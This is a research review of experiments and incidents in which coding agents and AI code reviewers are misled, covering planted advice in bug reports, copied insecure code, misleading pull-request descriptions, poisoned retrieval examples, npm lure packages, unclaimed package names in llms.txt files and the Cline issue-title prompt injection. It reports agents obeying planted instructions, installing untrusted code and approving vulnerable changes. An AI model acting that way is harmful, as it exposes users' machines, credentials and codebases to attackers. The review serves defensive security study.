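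With the original reports, 4.3% to 6.0% of the patches that passed their tests contained a weakness. The advice most clearly affected how often agents wrote sensitive information into logs. Peng and colleagues found that Kimi K2 did this 0.8% of the time without the advice and 54.2% of the time with it, while Qwen3-Coder went from 9.5% to 19.0%. Advice meant to introduce SQL injection, cross-site scripting or code injection, which all let hostile input run as commands or code, generally worked less often. Averaged over the four weaknesses, the advice's success rate was highest for Claude Sonnet 4 (14.0%) and GPT-5 mini (13.7%) among the four models.

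The researchers think agents accepted the logging because the request looked harmless. A bug report can legitimately ask for more logging, so the experiment measures obedience to a request as well as belief in a false claim. A general instruction to avoid risky patterns lowered Kimi K2's rate only to 43.3% and Qwen3-Coder's to 17.9%.

In another test, Peng and colleagues forced the agent's intermediate steps to match a recording of a clean run, and Kimi K2 still put the weakness in its code 47.5% of the time. They attribute this to contamination of the model's internal state. A simpler explanation is that the model could still read the altered report when it wrote the patch. Either way, a monitor that checked only the earlier steps would have detected nothing unusual.

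The experiment counted a patch as successful only if it passed its tests, so it can't show how often tests would catch an insecure patch. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example of how tests can miss one. An agent was supposed to repair code that ran a shell command unsafely. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the patch passed because the tests contained only harmless inputs.

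*Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) also altered bug reports. It counted a patch as vulnerable only if other code called the flawed function, since code that never runs does no harm. It notes that a similar attack by other researchers almost never succeeded in some settings for SQL injection and cross-site scripting, so success seems to depend heavily on the type of weakness.

The choice of tasks also affects how often agents write insecure code without an attack. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tested agents without any planted advice on 186 feature requests for which human programmers had written vulnerable code. With Claude Sonnet 4 in the harness SWE-agent, 57% of the solutions worked and 11.8% were secure. If the secure solutions were all among the working ones, about four in five working solutions were insecure. The same model's rate was about one in twenty on the unaltered SWE-bench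 reports, so an attack's success rate means little without a control on the same tasks.

### Existing code as a template

An agent can also adopt an insecure practice by imitating the code around it, without reading any advice. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

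Their first experiment had 96 tasks. In each, the agent had to build a small web application from a specification, in a project that contained up to five finished applications it did not need. The control project contained no other applications. The researchers measured the share of results that passed all functional tests and withstood a set of attacks. When the existing applications were insecure, this share fell by 2.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 4.5 points for GLM 5.3, with an average drop of 3.4 points across these two models and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the existing applications were secure, the share rose by 4.4 points on average.

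Each agent attempted each task only three times, so a drop of this size in any single agent's score could be due to chance. The average gap of 7.8 points between secure and insecure neighbors is stronger evidence. The score combines function with security, so some of the gap could come from code that didn't work. But when Sun and colleagues put just one type of weakness into the neighbors, the agents mainly introduced that same type. The effect was clearest for badly protected credentials, cross-site scripting, and path traversal, which lets an outsider reach files beyond the permitted folder.

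The second experiment produced much larger differences. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places in five C and C++ projects where the code had once contained a memory-safety flaw. They removed the code and asked the agent to write it again. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure and one in which it was less secure. Across five models, the share of secure results was 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the similar code was less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%, and the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also did worse.

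Each model made 100 attempts in each version, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect was probably larger than in the first experiment because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task. That also ruled out a neutral version without similar code, so the researchers couldn't separate the harm from bad examples from the help of good ones. They also picked places with similar code nearby, which makes copying more likely than in an average task. They checked only that the project compiled and that a known attack failed, and ran no functional tests that could have revealed the flaws.

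Instructions changed how much the agents copied. When the prompt told them to follow the project's style, the gap in the C and C++ tasks grew to between 39 and 55 points. With a warning not to copy bugs or a reminder about security, the gap was 11 to 32 points. The warning made the agents copy less overall, but not more selectively. In the web tasks, they benefited less from secure neighbors when given the warning than when told to follow the project's style.

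Sun and colleagues studied flaws that programmers leave by accident. They point out that deliberately planted code would exploit the same mechanism, but they did not test planted code.

### When a convention might be legitimate

Coding agents are usually right to follow a project's conventions, even odd ones, so a false convention is hard to catch. In an invented example, a company asks an agent to add a page where customers can download their invoices. The project's contributor guide explains that pages do not check permissions because a gateway in front of the application has already checked them. The dozen existing pages all follow this rule.

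The rule may be sound, since companies often check permissions in one place and a second check could block an automated job that has no user account. But if the gateway doesn't exist, or checks only that someone has logged in, any customer could download another customer's invoices.

If the company keeps the gateway's settings in a separate repository, the agent would find the same guide and pages whether the rule was true or false. The tests would also pass in both cases if they requested each invoice only as the customer who owns it. The commit history could show who added the rule and when, but honest newcomers edit documentation too, and the attacker behind xz Utils had a long record of useful work. To settle the question, the agent would have to look outside the repository. It could read the gateway's settings, request an invoice as the wrong customer on a test copy of the whole system,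 or ask someone who runs the gateway.

An agent can't simply reject every unusual rule, because it would also reject legitimate ones. If one unusual rule in a thousand were planted, the agent would raise 999 false alarms for each attack it caught. The published experiments measure how often agents accept bad code or bad advice, but rarely how often the same agents would reject an odd but legitimate convention.

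### Descriptions that vouch for a change

AI reviewers face the same difficulty, because they read the author's explanation of a change along with the code. In *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), Melo, Fogliato and colleagues reintroduced old flaws by reversing real security fixes, then submitted the changes as pull requests with 15 kinds of misleading description. Eight models each reviewed 1,062 of these pull requests, under instructions that did not mention security.

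Claims that the reviewer could not check worked best. When the description said that someone had already approved the change, or that other software required it, weaker models rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests. They rejected more than half when the description presented the change as a security improvement, because the code visibly removed a protection. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 did much better overall but still made mistakes. GLM-5 did worst with claims of earlier approval. It rejected over 80% of the changes it missed this way when the same code had a different description.

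Some of those reversals might have happened anyway, because each model reviewed each pull request only once. The benchmark also has no neutral descriptions, so it can compare misleading descriptions with one another but can't show how much any of them changes the reviews relative to a neutral one. It contains no legitimate changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Melo and colleagues also kept only the pull requests that had fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano in a first round, which makes the results look worse than they would on an unfiltered set, especially for those two models.

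In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues did include a neutral condition. They asked six models to look for flaws in 247 files with known vulnerabilities and in 250 repaired files. The prompt either took no position or asserted that the code was free of a specific type of flaw. The table shows how often the models reported a vulnerability:

| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files, "secure" claim | Repaired files, neutral prompt | Repaired files, "secure" claim |
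|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The high rates in the neutral condition are misleading, because the models reported problems in nearly all the repaired files too. Some of those reports identified other genuine bugs, but most were false alarms. Even in the vulnerable files, the models often described the wrong problem, from 46% of the time for Opus 4.5 to 71% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The claim that the code was secure mainly made the models less likely to report any problem. Sonnet 4.5 became better at telling vulnerable files from repaired ones, with a difference of about 21 points instead of 2, perhaps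 because the claim named the type of flaw to look for, but it still missed more of the vulnerable files than it did in the neutral condition.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with eight models and three programming languages. They kept the code the same and changed the supposed author, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier scan. Alarming information made models report more real flaws and more false ones in nearly equal measure, so their judgments did not become more accurate. On the researchers' measure of susceptibility, the wording of the task had the largest average effect (33.2%), followed by the earlier result (23.5%) and the author (18.4%). The wording is also the hardest of the three for an outside attacker to exploit, because an outsider doesn't normally write the reviewer's instructions. Some models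 reacted in the opposite direction to what the author's reputation or the earlier result suggested.

Alexopoulos and colleagues then tested two review tools that projects use in practice, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on changes that reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities. With a bare description that only named the changed files, the tools rejected 29 of the 33. Stock claims about the author's expertise or the correctness of the code produced only one additional approval in 264 attempts, and it did not recur in any of five repeats. In one case, a tool approved a change with the bare description but rejected it with a misleading one because the misleading description contradicted the code.

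These results look better than those from SEVRA-BENCH, possibly because the tools could search the project's full history. SEVRA-BENCH hid the history so that reviewers could not look up the original fix. But the tools did much worse when a language model rewrote the description after each rejection. They eventually approved 32 of the 33 changes, including the four they had approved with a bare description. When the researchers then removed the descriptions, commit messages and code comments, the tools again rejected all but those four. The code itself had not changed, so the text around it had caused the other 28 approvals.

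Neither project measured whether functional tests would have stopped the changes. The reviewers judged the code mainly by reading it, and Alexopoulos and colleagues did not let Claude Code run it.

### Insecure examples from a knowledge base

Retrieval systems can supply example code as well as documentation, and an insecure example can influence the answer just as insecure code in a project can. In *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko tested this with 85 programming tasks in Java and C, covering ten types of weakness. They added one insecure example for each task to a collection of 12,053 examples of repaired code.

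The best comparison comes from Code Llama 13B. The model produced the relevant weakness in 25 of 85 answers when given a secure example for each task, and in 77 when given an insecure one. When the insecure example also included a comment falsely calling the code safe, the number rose only to 79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The insecure code therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase. Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B each produced the weakness in 68 answers when given the insecure examples with false comments.

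These are small models, and they answered directly without working as agents. A language model decided which answers were insecure. This main judge found the weakness in 80% of Qwen's answers, while a second judge found it in all of them. Gadey and colleagues did not run functional tests, so it is unknown how many answers worked or whether tests would have revealed the problem.

They also wrote each insecure example to match a task they expected. On 50 unrelated tasks, the search returned an insecure example only eight times, and six of the resulting answers contained the weakness. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) likewise found that attackers do much worse when they don't know users' questions. In that study, insecure examples made the generated code less secure but barely changed how similar it was to the expected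 answer, so a developer who judged the code by whether it looked right would probably not have noticed the security problems.

### Warnings and questions

Agents can often recognize flaws in code they have just written. Sun and colleagues showed three of the agents vulnerable code from the C and C++ tasks and asked whether it contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time on average. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they were following similar code elsewhere. These explanations are consistent with the experiment, which had changed only that other code.

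The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unprompted. Opus 5.5 warned that its code might contain the flaw in 11.8% of vulnerable results and Opus 5 in 5.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. Asking for a review could catch many of these mistakes, but the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so it is unclear how often the agents would wrongly flag secure code.

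AI reviewers object more often, since their job is to reject bad changes. In SEVRA-BENCH, Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly called the pull request deceptive or malicious in about a quarter of its reviews. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%, although it also rejected most of the changes, so a reviewer can reject a bad change without suspecting its author.

None of these experiments measured how often an agent stops to ask a maintainer whether a suspicious convention is real, which is what the invoice example would require. They also didn't test whether a false statement about cryptography changes an agent's choice of algorithm. The closest evidence is from Sun and colleagues, whose web tasks included weak password protection, but only in existing code.

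There is also little evidence from real projects about how often security claims in pull requests are false. Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026), in *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*, plan to compare what people, bots and coding agents write about security with the results of scanning the code before and after each change. They have published the study's design but no results.

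## Incidents and field tests with working agents

Attackers have published malicious packages that coding agents then used, and researchers have seen agents install unfamiliar code on corporate networks. These cases show that the problem exists outside the laboratory but, like the reports of attacks on people, are little help in estimating how often it occurs. Investigators also seldom know what the agent had read or what its user had asked for.

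### Lure and payload packages

PromptMink, a campaign ReversingLabs described in April 2026, is the best-documented case of an agent bringing attackers' packages into a project. Pezo counted 60 packages, with more than 300 versions in total, published over seven months and nearly all on npm.

The attackers used two kinds of package. A lure package offers functions that a cryptocurrency developer might want and contains no malicious code. It depends on many well-known packages and on a few payload packages, which are disguised as small utilities and contain the malware. Installing the lure package also installs the payload packages.

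This arrangement protected the lure when somebody detected the payload. On October 7, 2025, npm removed an early payload package. The attackers republished the same code under a new name that day and updated the lure to point to it. They made a similar replacement on November 20, just as the security company JFrog published a report on part of the campaign. The lures stayed online throughout and kept any reputation they had built.

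The main lure's first two releases had no malicious dependency, so a careful reader would have found nothing wrong with them. From the third release on, the reader would have had to examine the lure's dependencies as well. The payload hid its malicious code behind functions that programs call in normal use, so npm's newer rule against install scripts would probably not have stopped it. Early versions searched the project folder for configuration files, which often contain passwords and keys. By March 2026, the payload could copy whole projects and give the attackers remote access to the machine.

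The packages are solid evidence for all of this. The attribution to the North Korean group Famous Chollima is an inference from the choice of targets, the hosting service, the design of the servers that received the stolen data, and the months of work on single packages.

### Two known uses

ReversingLabs found two cases of someone using a lure, and both involved an AI agent. In the first, from January 2026, an agent called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a website where AI agents post about their work, that it had created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke. In a later comment about the hardest part, it said the lure had a function it needed. Its owner also commented on this publicly. The evidence is the agent's own description, and Pezo does not say whether the malware ran or stole anything.

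The second case is better documented. On February 28, 2026, a commit (a recorded change to the code) added the same lure to an open-source program that trades cryptocurrency automatically, apparently an entry in a programming competition. The commit lists Claude Opus as a co-author. It added only the lure, which then brought in the payload, though ReversingLabs wrote in its headline that Claude added malware to the project. The trading program was also available on npm, so its users were exposed too.

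The commit is good evidence that Claude took part in the change, but it doesn't show who chose the package. Claude Code normally adds a co-author line to the commits it makes, even when the user has dictated every detail. Claude may have found the lure by searching, or the developer may have asked for it by name. Only a transcript of the session could settle this, and Pezo doesn't cite one. He writes that the program ran the malicious code and gave the attackers access to the user's wallets, but he documents no stolen funds.

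### Whether the attackers were aiming at agents

Pezo suggests that coding agents "might have been" the real targets of PromptMink. He points to the number of packages, to README files full of boasts about how well each package does its job, and to the two known uses. But the question-and-answer section at the end of his article presents the targeting of agents as fact. The article also claims that the group's packages have fooled agents more often than people, but it gives no count of either.

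The style of the README files is weak evidence that the attackers had agents in mind, because detailed documentation attracts human developers too. The style may also come from the language model the attackers used to write much of their material, since language models tend to produce thorough, enthusiastic documentation for any reader. The attackers left one of the model's questions to them in a README.

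The two known uses could also have come to light because agents are easier for investigators to find than people. Agents leave visible traces, such as posts on Moltbook and co-author lines in commits, while a person who installs a package usually leaves no public explanation. Most of the victims could still be people. Pezo describes the lures as bait that generally targets blockchain developers, and the same group had already deceived such developers with fake job interviews.

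Pezo's stronger point is that attackers can test a lure on the same model in private and rewrite it until it works, which is much harder to do with human victims. But he presents no evidence that the PromptMink attackers did this. ReversingLabs also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since the article recommends its tools for supplying coding agents with its data on malicious packages. That is no reason to doubt its analysis of the malware, which others can check against the published files. The claim about the attackers' intentions is harder to check, and the evidence is compatible with a campaign aimed at cryptocurrency developers whether or not they used agents.

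### Honest instructions with a missing package

An attacker can register an unclaimed package name that genuine documentation already recommends, without having to write a convincing package page. In July 2025 the security researcher Eriksen ran a command recommended in a database library's documentation, and it failed because the package did not exist (*npx Confusion*). If somebody had registered the name, Eriksen would have seen only a short request for confirmation, which doesn't show whether a package is legitimate. He writes that he would have agreed, as everyone does.

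The command used npx, which runs programs from npm packages. If the package is not on the machine, npx can download it from the registry. A program and its package can have different names, so if documentation gives only the program's name, npx may look for a package under a name that a stranger has registered or that nobody has.

Skills can spread the same mistake. Aikido, the security company that published Eriksen's article, also tracked an invented package name that a model had apparently made by combining the names of two real JavaScript tools. The name appeared in install commands in AI-written skills, which people copied into other projects until the name was in 237 GitHub repositories.

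That number counts repositories that contained the name, not installations or agents that tried to install the package, and many of the copies may have belonged to projects that nobody was using. A single hallucinated name spread to the 237 repositories through copying, which the measurements of invented names don't capture.

### The llms.txt field test

The largest field test so far used documentation that companies publish for agents. An llms.txt file is a plain-text guide to a website, written for AI models. Software companies often use it to explain how to install their products. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found 584,107 such files, two thirds of them produced by a plugin. Many site owners may therefore never have read their own file.

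In August 2026 Alon Hertz and other researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, reported what happened when they claimed names that such files mentioned. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that they scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. They found 8,265 files, of which 120, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives the same figures, though accounts of the work differ in some details.

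Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* instead gives 8,565 files and 237 faulty references. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, gives the same file count and says more than 237 names were available to outsiders. One of the two file counts is probably a typing error, since they differ by a single digit. The 120 and the 237 can both be right, because the first counts files and the second counts references, and one file can contain several references. The match with Aikido's 237 repositories is a coincidence.

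By Schneier's figures, about 1.9% of the domains had the problem. This rate probably covers only companies that publish an llms.txt file, since 三村 reports that the researchers started with about 15,000 companies and obtained files from 6,214 domains. It doesn't describe llms.txt files in general, most of which belong to other kinds of website.

The faulty references pointed to six package registries, including PyPI and npm, and to expired domains and abandoned addresses on hosting services. Some names had never existed, while others were misspelled or out of date. An abandoned domain can be as dangerous as an unclaimed package if the instructions tell the reader to download and run a script from it.

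### Callbacks from corporate machines

The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published packages that contacted their server when run. 三村 says the packages harmlessly reported their installation, and that the researchers did not steal data or try to stay on the machines. The first callback arrived within four minutes. 三村 says Hertz identified its source as a Fortune 500 company, and that a callback from another Fortune 500 company followed within an hour. Schneier mentions only one callback from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, followed by a few dozen more from large companies and startups. The researchers withheld the companies' names because repairs were still in progress, so outsiders can't confirm who they were.

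A callback alone doesn't show whether it came from an agent, a person who typed the same command, or a security company's automated scanner, so the researchers had their packages record the chain of parent processes. A program's parent is the program that started it, and the operating system keeps a record of this. If a developer types an install command, the chain normally leads from the package manager to a terminal window. If an agent runs the command, the agent's own program appears further up the chain. The researchers used these records to identify Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent.

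These records are strong evidence that agents carried out some of the installs, but Schneier doesn't say how many of the callbacks had an agent in the chain. The records also show only which program issued the command, not what the agent had read. A user may have copied the instruction from the website and pasted it into the conversation, or approved the command when the agent asked. The same names may also have appeared in other documentation that the agent used.

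A separate laboratory test partly fills this gap. 三村 reports that the researchers tried five model configurations and two agent programs on tasks that mentioned only a vendor's name. In some cases, the agents looked for the vendor's documentation on their own and installed the unregistered package it recommended. An agent given an ordinary request can therefore install a stranger's code without the user pointing it to the file. The corporate installs may have happened the same way, but the process records aren't enough to prove it.

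The test also can't show how often agents refuse. A package can send a callback only after a machine has run it, so the researchers' server has no record of agents that read the instruction and declined, or that looked up the package and became suspicious. For example, 40 callbacks could come from 50 agents that saw the instructions, a compliance rate of 80%, or from 50,000, a rate of 0.08%.

Other records could narrow the range. A company's web server can record how often agents request its llms.txt file, and a registry can record how often someone looks up a package without downloading it. Neither would show why an agent stopped, but combined with the callbacks they would give a rough rate. Without them, the test shows only that some agents on corporate machines accept such documentation. Hertz's conclusion, quoted by Schneier, that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question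 them" goes beyond that evidence.

### Malware already in place

During the scan, the researchers found that somebody had already exploited one of these mistakes. Clerk, a company that provides login services, had published instructions for agents that used a program's name instead of its package's name. According to 三村, an outsider had registered the program's name on npm and uploaded a package that, during installation, sent information about the user's machine to an outside server. After the researchers reported the problem, Clerk corrected the instructions, which now name the official package.

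The malicious package and the faulty instruction both existed, but the connection between them is less certain. The registrant may have found the name in Clerk's documentation, or may have guessed that people would confuse the program with its package. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether an agent installed the package. The same uncertainty surrounds the malware found under names that models invent.

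The instruction was an honest mistake by Clerk, and it became dangerous only when somebody else claimed the name. Nobody had to deceive Clerk or alter its website, so the instruction was not a planted claim. Checking who wrote the file would not have helped, because it came from Clerk.

An attacker who could edit a company's llms.txt file could plant a false instruction with the same authority. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) examined 736 hosting and infrastructure companies and found 110 that published the file. It concluded that none of them had a control that would detect a change, although internal monitoring may not be visible from outside. Common Crawl found prompt injections in a few of the files in its archive, but the site owners may have written them, so they don't prove that attackers have altered other companies' files.

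### An issue title that gave orders

The Cline incident of February 2026 began with the title of a GitHub bug report, which almost anyone could write. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, had set up another agent, based on Claude, to sort these reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that each report's title became part of that agent's instructions. A stranger could therefore write a title that made the agent install code from outside the project, and could then use the project's automated build system to reach the credentials for publishing new releases.

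About a week after Khan's disclosure, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's npm package. That version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the machines of people who updated in the hours before Cline's developers withdrew it. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was small compared with what the attacker could have done with the same access.

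The flaw and the unauthorized release are both well established. The link between them is inferred, but it is plausible because the flaw exposed the kind of credential that the attacker used. The case is also closer to an explicit malicious command than to a planted claim, since the attacker only needed the agent to obey a title. Cline's users, like those of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, received an update under the right name from the official registry, so they had little chance to notice anything.

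### A repository with no malicious files

0DIN, Mozilla's program for finding security flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack that closely resembles a normal setup task. Its researchers built a repository whose files contained no malicious code. When a coding agent followed the setup instructions, the software stopped with an error message that included a command to initialize it. The agent ran the command to fix the error, and the command fetched malicious code from a source the researchers controlled. Inspecting the repository beforehand would not have revealed that code.

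Bagmar and Saraf, by contrast, found that agents did not follow the install suggestion in an error message in any of 90 runs, but the files in their project showed that the suggestion was wrong. In 0DIN's repository, the recommended command belonged to software that the project openly used, and nothing in the files contradicted it. Many legitimate programs need a setup step like this before they first run.

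The actions also differed. Bagmar and Saraf tested whether agents would install an additional package, while 0DIN's agent only had to finish a setup it had already begun. An agent could be reliably suspicious of unfamiliar packages and still run an unfamiliar command from a package it had accepted. The 0DIN demonstration shows that this can happen, but it provides no failure rate to compare with the 90 runs, and its designers could keep adjusting the repository until the attack worked.

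Asking an agent to look for security problems doesn't necessarily protect the user's machine either. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, demonstrated that an attacker could run code on the machine through agents that were analyzing an untrusted codebase for such problems. Companies advertise this kind of analysis as a defensive use of AI.

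## What agents' pull requests show about their dependency choices

Coding agents also choose unsafe dependency versions when nobody is known to be deceiving them. Researchers need to know how often this happens to judge how much an attack increases the risk. The best evidence comes from pull requests, which show changes to a project's dependency manifest, so researchers can compare the chosen versions with lists of published security flaws.

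*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the dataset that most of these studies use. It contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers usually use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects that each have more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). The data end on August 1, 2025, so they cover none of the current models.

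### Known-vulnerable versions

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, compared these agent pull requests with 6,618 that the dataset labels as human. They found 117,062 dependency changes across seven package ecosystems. Whenever a pull request added or updated a package, they checked whether the new version had a flaw that was already public at the time:

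| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of these with a patched release available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of these that need a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerable dependency | 826 | 1,975 |
| Balance (fixed minus introduced) | -98 | +1,316 |

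In 2.1% of their selections, agents chose a vulnerable version even though a patched release already existed. People did so in 1.4% of theirs.

The agents' mistakes were also harder to correct because fixing them more often required a major upgrade, which changes the first number of a version, for example from 1 to 2, and often forces developers to change their own code. Agents may have picked more releases from old major versions because they remembered them from training. Singla and colleagues did not test this explanation, but Sharma and colleagues later saw agents write outdated versions from memory. The upgrade figures from Singla and colleagues cover all 924 selections, including those with no patch at the time, so some of the upgrades are to patches released later.

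Agents and people introduced nearly the same number of critical flaws, 290 and 305, or about 0.8 per 100 selected packages in both groups. Critical flaws were 12.0% of the agents' total and 23.3% of the people's, because agents introduced more flaws overall (2,418, compared with 1,309) and the extra ones were all in the less severe categories. One package version can have several flaws, and these totals count each one.

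### Why the balances differ so much

Singla and colleagues describe the balance as a count of vulnerabilities, but their method counts dependency changes. Agents introduced 265 more vulnerable dependencies than people did and fixed 1,149 fewer. About four fifths of the resulting gap of 1,414 between the balances therefore comes from agents fixing fewer vulnerable dependencies.

If agents had chosen vulnerable versions at the human rate of 1.64%, they would have introduced about 617 instead of 924, and their balance would have been +209. If they had kept their own error rate but matched the human rate of fixes, the balance would have been about +790. (People fixed a vulnerable dependency in 5.85% of their updates and removals, and agents in 2.82%.)

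The number of fixes depends heavily on the work each group was doing. An agent adding a button to a web page has no reason to update an old networking library with a known flaw, while a maintainer working through security alerts might fix twenty such libraries. Both could make bad selections at the same rate and still end up with opposite balances. The agents' negative balance therefore doesn't show that they are bad at fixing vulnerable dependencies when someone asks them to.

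The balance also includes pull requests that maintainers never accepted. It describes what agents and people proposed, not the net effect on the projects.

### How often agents make these decisions

Singla and colleagues found that agents made about 1.6 dependency changes per pull request and people about 9.6. Of the agents' changes, 45% added a package, 29.5% removed one and 25.5% changed a version. Each time they chose a version, agents were more likely than people to choose a vulnerable one. But people introduced about 10 vulnerable versions per 100 pull requests and agents fewer than 3, because people changed many more dependencies at a time.

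*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found far fewer additions in 26,760 pull requests from the same collection, covering TypeScript and JavaScript (counted together), Python, Go and C#. Agents imported an external library in 21.8% of the pull requests but added a new dependency to a manifest in only 1.3%. This suggests that agents mostly use packages the project already has.

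The 1.3% is probably too low, however. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 added packages, or 0.08 per pull request. Singla and colleagues' figures, from largely the same data, imply about 0.71, nine times as many. The biggest anomaly is in TypeScript and JavaScript, where Twist and Zhang found only 9 of 7,480 pull requests adding a dependency, although agents imported an external library in 2,847. Those nine added more than ten packages each on average, so the program may have mainly detected the manifests of new projects. Twist and Zhang acknowledge that their text patterns can miss cases because they had only the changed lines of each file.

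Singla and colleagues may instead have overcounted selections, for example by counting a package several times when a project has several manifests. The error rate per selection is therefore better established than the number of selections an agent makes.

Twist and Zhang also found that 75% of the added dependencies specified a version, which they consider good practice. Specifying a version makes a project's behavior more predictable, but pinning an exact old release keeps that release's flaws. The newest release is not always safer, though, as the LiteLLM attack showed.

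### Differences between agents

Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 agent pull requests, or 65%, while Claude Code opened only 459. The 2.46% error rate therefore mainly reflects how Codex behaved in mid-2025. Singla and colleagues report only a combined rate, so it is unknown whether some agents chose vulnerable versions much more often than others.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) did find large differences between the same five agents, although it examined the code they wrote and not the packages they chose. Developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests within 90 days, compared with 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of those by people. Kraishan also searched the added code for insecure patterns, such as passwords written directly into it, and found at least one in 2.5% of Codex's pull requests and 9.5% of Claude Code's. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines,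 compared with 61 to 96 for the other agents, so there was more code in which to find a match.

Overall, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained insecure patterns, compared with 4.6% of people's. The agents' work was therefore not less secure in every respect, despite their higher rate of vulnerable dependencies.

The mix of agents in the dataset also doesn't reflect how much developers use each one. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that a count based on pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters visible in commits.

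### Whether the groups are comparable

Singla and colleagues call the human pull requests only a "contextual baseline", because they don't know whether agents and people had similar tasks. The agents' tasks also vary with how developers use them. For example, Copilot works on issues that maintainers assign to it, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

The two groups also come from different projects. When Kraishan built a fairer comparison, only 9,750 of the agent pull requests were in projects that also had suitable human ones. This kind of mismatch can reverse a result. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of all agent pull requests received no review, compared with 35% of human ones. In projects that had both, 29% of agent pull requests went unreviewed, a lower share than for human ones. Singla and colleagues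 did not repeat their comparison within shared projects, so differences between the projects could explain some of the gap in error rates.

People also influence what agents submit. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that when a developer uses Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, the agent submits its work from the developer's account. The developer may have chosen the package or corrected the version beforehand. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, only about 60% of the agents' output ended up in commits. Agents working alone may therefore make more mistakes than the pull requests show, although developers may also have added some of the mistakes. Later review probably corrected few of them, since Duma and colleagues' figures imply that a person reviewed only about 16% of the agent pull requests.

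### Bots and hidden agents in the human group

Some of the pull requests labeled as human were not written by people. Li, Zhang and Hassan explained in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) that they formed the human group by excluding pull requests from the known agents, which left other automated accounts in it. Duma and colleagues checked the same 6,618 pull requests and removed 1,044 (16%) that a bot or an AI agent had written.

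Bot pull requests counted in the human group would raise its number of fixes, because many bots exist to update dependencies. *Who Said CVE?* (2026) searched pull requests for identifiers of known vulnerabilities and found that two update bots, Dependabot and Renovate, accounted for most of the bots' mentions. If each of the 1,044 removed pull requests had contributed one fix and no vulnerable version, the human balance would fall from +1,316 to +272. The real effect could be smaller or larger, since some of these pull requests came from AI agents and a single pull request can update many packages.

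*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) reports even more contamination in a different collection, which covers only code for setting up servers and networks. Bots had opened about a third of the apparently human pull requests, and 12.3% of the rest contained traces of AI agents. The share with such traces grew between January 2025 and May 2026.

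Other uses of agents leave no trace. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that developers can easily configure the main agents not to mark their work, and hypothesizes that undetected use is substantial. Agent work hidden in the human group would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Update bots probably make the groups look less alike, because they make the human group look better at fixing dependencies than people are.

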